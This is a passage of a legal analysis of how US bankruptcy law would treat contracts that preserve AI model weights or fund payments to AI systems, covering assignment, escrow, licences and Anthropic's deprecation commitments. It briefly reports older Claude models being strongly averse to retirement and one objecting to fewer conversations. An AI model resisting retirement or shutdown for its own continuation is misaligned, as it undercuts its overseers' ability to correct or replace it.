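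A software and storage agreement gets none of these protections. Even a landlord may have to prove that its property is a shopping centre to get them, which depends on facts such as whether the shops have a common landlord and share a car park (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). Section 365(l) lets any landlord demand a deposit from the new tenant, but it too applies only to leases.

Still, McMahon thought the $50 million clause might well have shown adequate assurance under the ordinary standard. The foundation could therefore describe in its contract the finances, security and storage it would expect from anyone holding the weights. Section 365(f) would prevent the foundation from enforcing these terms as a condition of transfer, but a judge could treat them as evidence of what the parties considered adequate.

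### A promise to keep a file for 20 years

Suppose the developer goes bankrupt soon after signing, with nearly all of the 20 years left. A buyer wants the evaluation software and offers to take over the agreement. A judge would first have to decide whether keeping the weights is a material part of the bargain. It almost certainly is, since it is one of the two main things the foundation received for its software.

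The judge would then ask whether this buyer is likely to perform the contract. The buyer must at least be acquiring the weights. If it wanted the software and had told the estate to delete the old models, it would have made itself unable to perform, as AWG did. Otherwise, it could show that it has secure storage in more than one place, staff to check that the copies still work, and enough money for the annual payments. A solvent company that already runs data centres should easily manage this, especially if it puts a year's payments into escrow.

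A buyer's willingness to keep a promise is harder to prove than its ability. The comments to the Uniform Commercial Code treat a decline in either as a threat to the bargain, but the evidence in these cases mostly concerned money and experience. Storing a file costs little, but a buyer could easily delete it, and the foundation might not find out for years. If the buyer had broken similar promises, it would resemble the corner-cutter in the comments, and a judge could demand more than its word. A buyer with a clean record could probably satisfy the court with a manager's testimony that it intends to comply.

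The "more likely than not" standard of proof looks odd when applied to a long promise. A buyer with a 3% chance of failing each year has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years, while one with a 4% chance of failing each year has a 44% chance. A judge who applied the standard to the whole term would have to accept the first buyer and refuse the second, though nobody can measure the risk of failure that precisely.

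Horan and Drain made no such calculation, and other judges probably wouldn't either. Transform set aside one year's payments on a lease that runs until 2091, and Alcon mainly had to show that it could pay for the rights and one film. A court would probably examine the buyer's present finances closely and largely assume it could meet its obligations in later years. The court would do this only once, before the transfer, even if the buyer's finances later worsened.

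The foundation should therefore use the hearing to ask for protection that doesn't depend on the buyer's survival. The most useful protection would be a second copy of the weights, held by an independent custodian whose fees the buyer has paid in advance. If the agreement doesn't require this, the judge may be reluctant to impose it on a buyer with good finances and a clean record. But a buyer whose evidence is weak, or who wants to close the sale quickly, may well offer it.

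## What happens to clauses that protect promises to AI systems

Researchers have proposed several ways to hold a promise on an AI system's behalf, and the choice affects how much of the promise would survive a bankruptcy.

### Who would hold the promise

Under Redwood Research's 2025 proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, a developer that makes a deal with an AI system donates money to a foundation and earmarks it for that system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until society is stable and people can judge whether the system kept its side of the deal. The trustees and the system would then decide how to spend it, perhaps on a cause the system cares about or on computing power to work out what it values.

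If the developer goes bankrupt after paying the donation, the money belongs to the foundation, and the developer's creditors can rarely get it back. If the developer has only promised to pay, the foundation is one more unsecured creditor. The proposal describes a donation that is actually paid, but a company short of cash would presumably prefer to make a promise.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests that the developer contract with several individuals instead of a foundation. Because a contract needs obligations on both sides, each person would agree to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. In return, the developer would pay that person if it turned out that the systems had complied with the deal and would spend the money acceptably. Each person would also promise the AI systems to spend the money as the systems ask. No court would enforce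 that promise, so the systems would suggest people they trust, preferably in several countries.

This arrangement reduces dependence on any one person, but it exposes the money to each person's creditors. Because the promise to the AI systems has no legal force, the money belongs to whoever receives it. If that person went bankrupt, the money would go into their bankruptcy estate, whereas money held by trustees in a valid trust would not go into the trustees' estates.

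Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal personhood and the right to sue, according to *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which expresses doubt that this is desirable or feasible. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Salib thinks AI systems should have the right to own property and make contracts whether or not they are sentient. It points out that corporations already do both without being conscious.

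Giving AI systems legal rights would remove the need for a human representative, but it wouldn't change section 365. An AI system with a contract would be a counterparty like any other, and most counterparties that lost cases over anti-assignment clauses were legal persons with good lawyers. The estate could still sell the system's weights unless the law also changed who owned them.

In the comments on the 2025 proposal, its author came to think that credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from the legal mechanism. That may be true of the AI system's trust in its representative, but in bankruptcy even an honest representative can't spend money that has gone to the developer's creditors.

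### What developers have promised so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the clearest promise about model weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reported that the company made an exception and kept that model available, but has made no similar commitment for future models.

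Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, qualifies the promise about weights in two ways. Anthropic may delete weights in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it, and it says it will "try to find a way" to preserve them if the company ceases to exist.

None of these published promises looks like a contract. Anthropic named no representative who could enforce them and received nothing in return. The constitution also says its title doesn't imply a "rigid legal document". If Anthropic went bankrupt, the estate would have no contract to assume or reject, and probably nobody would have a claim. The managers could keep the weights if storage was cheap, but a buyer would not be bound by the promise.

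It is also unclear when a company's lifetime ends. A company in Chapter 11 still exists, and so does one whose new owners have bought all its shares. After a sale of assets, the old company may survive for years as a shell while somebody else owns the weights. The promise would still be in force, but the company that made it would have no weights to preserve. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed the objection that the promise makes the models' survival depend on the company's, and suggested that Anthropic commit to having others take over the task.

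Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers wording for a policy under which a developer would save the weights of every deployed model, unless the model asked otherwise, so that it could later compensate the model for harm suffered while helping. The developer would also keep the prompts from experiments in which it had deceived a model. But the draft makes no firm commitment to compensate, because nobody has worked out the details, so a policy like this would preserve evidence for a claim but would not create one.

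Congress has given privacy policies special protection in bankruptcy. Under section 363(b)(1) of the Code, a trustee who wants to sell customers' personal information must either follow the policy that was in force when the company filed or go through a review by a privacy ombudsman and the court. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law firm's guide, describes the 2025 case in which the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data. The court looked at the formal policy on the filing date, not at everything the company had written on its website. No similar provision covers a developer's published policy on its models. Congress could write one, and it would protect existing promises that no contract covers.

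### What a buyer would be buying

Lawyers began to write seriously about AI companies in bankruptcy in 2026, but mostly about problems other than promises to AI systems. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, considers companies that have adapted someone else's model or that use one over the internet. Such a company's most valuable asset may be a licence it can't transfer. The paper excludes debtors that develop and provide their own models, which are the kind of company most likely to make promises to a model.

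Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases that show how courts will treat AI assets. The best-known failure, Builder.ai, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, but its case mostly raised questions of fraud and exaggerated claims about AI.

The law commonly protects model weights as trade secrets, if it protects them at all, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. That protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep the weights secret, and failing companies have often cut their security staff. The firm also notes that models lose value quickly as newer ones appear. An old model's weights may therefore be worth almost nothing to a buyer. That would make a promise to keep them cheap to perform, but it would also mean that nobody except the foundation has much reason to care if they disappear.

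A developer may also lack the right to give the foundation a copy of the weights. If it built its model on another company's model or trained it on licensed data, the licences may restrict what it can do with the result. As Chafetz and colleagues point out, bankruptcy doesn't enlarge the debtor's rights. A representative should therefore check that the developer is allowed to hand over the weights before relying on a promise to do so.

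### The foundation's three clauses

No court has ruled on a contract like the foundation's, so any answer is a prediction based on the statute and on cases about warehouses, casinos and film rights. The table compares Delaware, which uses the hypothetical test, with Massachusetts, where the First Circuit's actual test binds the bankruptcy courts. It again assumes that the developer files for bankruptcy after five years, with its payments up to date and fifteen years left on the contract. It also assumes that copyright law lets the foundation refuse to license its evaluation software to a stranger.

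| What the foundation wants to enforce | Delaware | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement ends on insolvency | Probably possible, with the court's permission | No |
| The developer hands over a copy of the weights on insolvency | Probably not | No |
| Nobody else may take over the agreement without consent | Yes, because of copyright law | Yes, because of copyright law |
| The developer may not sell the weights without consent | Not if the estate rejects the agreement | Not if the estate rejects the agreement |
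| The foundation may leave if control changes | Probably, but it adds little | Probably |

The insolvency clause is more likely to be enforceable in Delaware because the ban on ipso facto clauses has an exception, in section 365(e)(2), for contracts that the law makes non-transferable. A court that uses the hypothetical test for section 365(c)(1) would probably read the exception's similar wording the same way. The foundation could then ask the court to lift the stay and allow the foundation to end the agreement.

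The foundation needs the copy of the weights more than it needs to end the agreement, but section 365(e)(2) only restores a party's power to end or change a contract. Section 541(c)(1), which keeps the debtor's property in the estate despite an insolvency clause, has no such exception. The foundation could argue that the developer loses nothing by making a copy. That is fair for a retired model, but a buyer would pay for a current model's weights largely because nobody else has them. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the duty to deliver the copy would be an unperformed promise from before the bankruptcy. Breaking such a promise normally gives the other side a claim for money, and the developer would keep the file.

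The no-transfer clause covers both the agreement and the weights. Copyright law restores the foundation's veto over transfers of the agreement, which section 365(f) would otherwise take away. That veto doesn't help much with the weights, because the estate can reject the agreement and sell them separately. Companies in Chapter 11 often sell assets "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes them free of the seller's debts and most other claims. The foundation's right to object to a sale of the weights is only a promise by the developer, so it probably wouldn't bind the buyer. If the estate keeps the agreement, it has to keep this promise too. Selling the weights would then be a breach, and the foundation could probably ask the estate to pay its damages in full.

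The change-of-control clause matters most in Massachusetts, where the developer could keep the agreement while a buyer acquired the developer's shares. A court should usually let the foundation use the clause to leave the agreement. In Delaware, the developer already needs the foundation's consent to keep the agreement, so the clause adds little.

All three clauses suit the foundation poorly because commercial lawyers wrote them for customers who want to leave a failing supplier, while the foundation wants the developer's promise to continue. If the foundation ends the agreement, the annual payments stop and nobody has a duty to keep the weights. Even if an insolvency clause worked exactly as written, the foundation would give up fifteen years of payments in return for a copy of the weights.

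### When the override helps

The rules on these clauses matter only if the contract is valuable to the estate. Suppose storing the weights costs $100,000 a year, which brings the developer's total cost under the agreement to $2.1 million a year. If the developer could buy equally good evaluation software for $1.5 million, it would reject the agreement. Even with all three clauses in place, the foundation would then get only about $3 million for the lost payments, at ten cents on the dollar, and perhaps something for the weights.

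If similar software would cost $3 million a year, the agreement saves the business $900,000 a year, and the estate will want to keep it or sell it. The override may then help the AI system, because a buyer that takes over the agreement has to pay the full $2 million a year and keep the weights. Over fifteen years the foundation would receive $30 million, ten times what it would get after a rejection. The foundation would also be entitled to adequate assurance that the buyer will perform.

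A representative might still object to a particular buyer, such as one with a bad record on safety. But if the agreement ends, that buyer may still get the weights, without any duty to preserve them. The foundation should therefore refuse a buyer only if it has a realistic chance of getting a better one.

A buyer could also perform the contract and still leave the model with little that it values. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to the way developers retire models and describes evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it. One model reportedly objected to having fewer conversations and then none, which a promise to keep a file doesn't address. If the representative thinks the model should sometimes run, the contract has to specify how often and who pays, which makes the agreement more expensive and easier to reject.

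### What the veto is worth

Refusing consent in Delaware would end the promise, so the veto is useful only for bargaining. In the example, the agreement saves the business $13.5 million over the remaining fifteen years, before discounting. The estate should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to keep the agreement.

A copy of a retired model's weights would cost the estate very little, so the foundation could also ask for several years' payments in advance. If it demanded $15 million extra, the estate would do better to reject the agreement and buy the other software. In Massachusetts, the developer may keep the agreement without the foundation's consent, so the foundation can ask for concessions only if the estate wants to sell the agreement to someone else.

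The foundation also has to decide what the AI system would want it to ask for. The system might care much more about its weights than about the money, or the reverse. Normally the foundation could ask it, but the estate controls the weights and may refuse to run them. Interviews like those Anthropic holds when it retires a model could help, if the foundation received a copy and the interviewer had asked the right questions. Without such a record, the foundation would have to guess during a sale that may take only a few weeks.

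Alternatively, the foundation could give up most of its veto when it signs. In the contract, it could consent to the developer keeping the agreement in bankruptcy and to any transfer to a buyer that also acquires the weights and accepts every duty. Express consent to both steps would satisfy even the court in *Sunterra*, which treated them separately, and the reasoning in *Crivella* also supports this approach. The foundation would lose the chance to demand a copy during the bankruptcy. But the greater danger is probably that a buyer will leave the agreement behind, and consenting in advance removes a common reason to do so.

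### Payment that comes years later

A deal with an AI system may require the developer to pay long after the system has done its part, which looks a little like a loan to the developer. Because the Ninth Circuit read "financial accommodations" broadly in *Svenhard's*, a case about a bakery's pension debt, a creditor in California could argue that years of deferred pay are an accommodation too. If that argument succeeded, the estate could neither keep nor transfer the contract, even under the actual test, and the promise to pay would become an unsecured claim.

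The argument is fairly weak if the contract explains the delay properly. In Redwood Research's proposal, the delay gives people time to check whether the AI system cooperated, whereas the bakery couldn't afford its debt. The representative also hasn't lent the developer anything, and the system that did the work isn't a party to the contract. The argument would be stronger if the developer could have paid at once but asked for ten more years because it was short of cash.

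A more common problem is that only the developer still has obligations under the contract, so the contract isn't executory and all that remains is the debt. The court may then have to value a claim that depends on facts nobody can yet establish. Section 502(c) of the Code requires the court to estimate such a claim if waiting for those facts would unduly delay the case.

Suppose the developer promised the foundation $10 million in 2040 if experts then concluded that the model had been honest. If a judge put the chance of that at 40%, the claim might be $4 million, ignoring interest, and if creditors received ten cents on the dollar, the foundation would get $400,000. The payment was delayed until 2040 so that experts would have better tools for examining the model, but the judge would have to estimate the chance without those tools. The foundation would also receive the money whether or not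 the model had been honest, so the payment would be a poor way to reward honesty.

### Recommending a stranger

Suppose that, under the scheme with several trusted people, a well-known researcher has agreed to recommend a developer to AI systems for ten years. After three years, the developer goes bankrupt and sells its contracts to a company the researcher distrusts. Does the researcher now have to recommend the buyer?

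A bankrupt developer probably can't transfer its contract with the researcher to another company. Contract law generally doesn't let one side transfer its rights if that would materially change what the other side has to do. Recommending a company the researcher has studied is a different task from recommending a stranger, and the researcher's reputation depends on being right. The personal-services argument is much stronger here than it was for Warner Bros. in *Village Roadshow*, because the contract names a human being and the developer is paying for that person's honesty. Section 365(c)(1) should therefore stop the transfer unless the researcher consents. If a judge allowed it anyway and the researcher refused to perform, the dispute would be about damages, because courts very rarely order people to perform personal services.

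The researcher has less protection if the developer keeps the contract. In Massachusetts, the developer could keep it while a buyer acquired the developer's shares. Legally, the researcher would still be recommending the same company, though its new owners might have dismissed everyone who made it trustworthy. In Delaware, the researcher could refuse to let the developer keep the contract, but this might end the payment for the AI systems as well as the duty to recommend.

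A good contract would separate these two things. The researcher would have to recommend the developer only while honestly believing it deserved it. This condition would apply from the first day, whoever owned the company, so it wouldn't be a disguised restriction on transfer. The researcher would also still have a real obligation, because they couldn't stop recommending the developer simply because they wanted to. Under the contract, the developer would still owe whatever the AI systems had earned before the recommendation stopped. In bankruptcy that debt might be worth only a few cents on the dollar, but the researcher wouldn't have to mislead anyone to collect it.

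If the researcher only had to make one recommendation and has already made it, the contract is no longer executory, so section 365 doesn't apply and the researcher just has a claim for the money. The drafters included the recommendation to make the contract binding, but if the researcher has to keep making it for years, that also brings the contract under section 365.

### Safer designs

The bankruptcy estate can reject any contract that costs more than it brings in, so the safest designs move the money and the model weights out of the developer's control early.

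For money, this means paying into a trust or an independent foundation at the start. To provide $2 million a year for twenty years, the developer would need to deposit about $25 million if the investments earned 5% a year. The main weakness of this design is that few young companies want to part with so much cash for this purpose. Smaller yearly deposits are more realistic, but they protect only the money the developer has already paid in.

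The transfer also has to happen while the company is healthy. Under the Code, a trustee can generally look back two years for transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return, and many states' laws allow four. A trustee could argue that an AI developer received no value for the money because it already owned the model and could use its work without paying. The developer's best reply would be that the deal produced something it couldn't otherwise get, such as evidence that the model had been sabotaging research. A trustee may also recover some payments that the developer made on old debts in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the developer controlled the foundation.

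Another difficulty arises if the trust returns the money to the developer when the AI system turns out to have broken the deal. The right to get the money back belongs to the bankruptcy estate, so creditors would have a strong interest in proving that the system misbehaved. The trust deed could instead send the money to an unrelated charity, so that nobody in the bankruptcy would gain from a finding against the system.

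Baker Donelson recommends placing a model's weights in escrow and releasing them when the developer becomes insolvent. Escrow with an independent custodian is a good idea, but it is risky to make insolvency the only trigger for release. Once the bankruptcy has begun, the estate can argue that sections 365(e) and 541(c) forbid a release caused solely by insolvency. It is safer for the foundation to own its copy from the day of deposit, or for release to depend on something the developer does or fails to do.

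For example, the agreement could require the developer to confirm every six months that its own copies still work, and the custodian would release the deposited copy if the developer missed two confirmations in a row. This would apply to a rich company that lost interest as well as to a bankrupt one, much like the rule about closed showrooms in *Lee West*. But a bankrupt developer may keep sending confirmations until the day it sells or deletes the weights. The stay may also delay the release if the estate still has rights in the deposited copy. A release on a fixed date, or whenever the developer retires the model, would depend less on the developer's conduct during a crisis.

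The greatest objection to depositing a model's weights with a custodian is security. A stolen copy of a powerful model could do a lot of harm, and a careless custodian could destroy the secrecy that gives the weights legal protection. Developers will therefore resist depositing a current model. They may more easily accept depositing a model when it is retired, but a company that fails before then will not have deposited it. The weights may also be useless without the software and hardware to run them, so the custodian would need those too, or the money to obtain them.

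The developer could strengthen the deposit by giving the foundation a licence to hold the weights and, under agreed safeguards, to run them. Congress added section 365(n) to the Code in 1988, after *Lubrizol* alarmed technology companies, as Contreras recounts. The section lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its rights when a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract, if it keeps paying any royalties. If the contract provides for a copy, the estate must hand one over on request and may not stop the licensee from collecting it from a custodian. A licence to weights protected as a trade secret probably qualifies, according to Baker Donelson, and the right generally survives a sale of the business.

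This suits the foundation unusually well because it takes effect when the estate rejects the contract, which is what the foundation has most reason to fear. However, section 365(n) preserves only the right to use what the licence covers. It wouldn't make the estate pay $2 million a year, maintain the model or provide computers to run it. And if the developer had let the weights leak, there might be no trade secret left to license.

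The invented contract already contains a licence in the other direction, from the foundation to the developer. This can protect the payments as well, if the software is worth more to the business than the promise costs. The promise and the licence should be in a single agreement, because if they were separate, the estate could try to keep the software and reject the promise. But the foundation would have to own valuable software and keep it valuable for twenty years, although software becomes outdated quickly. It would in effect have to run a software company in order to protect a model, and its trustees might not be good at both.

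If a developer keeps a promise to pay within days, a later bankruptcy can disturb little. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. Offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to raise the objection with Fish, so the experiment doesn't show that models care about being paid. Quick payment works when people can soon check what an AI system has done, such as reporting a security flaw, but not when the system promises good behaviour that may take ten years to verify.
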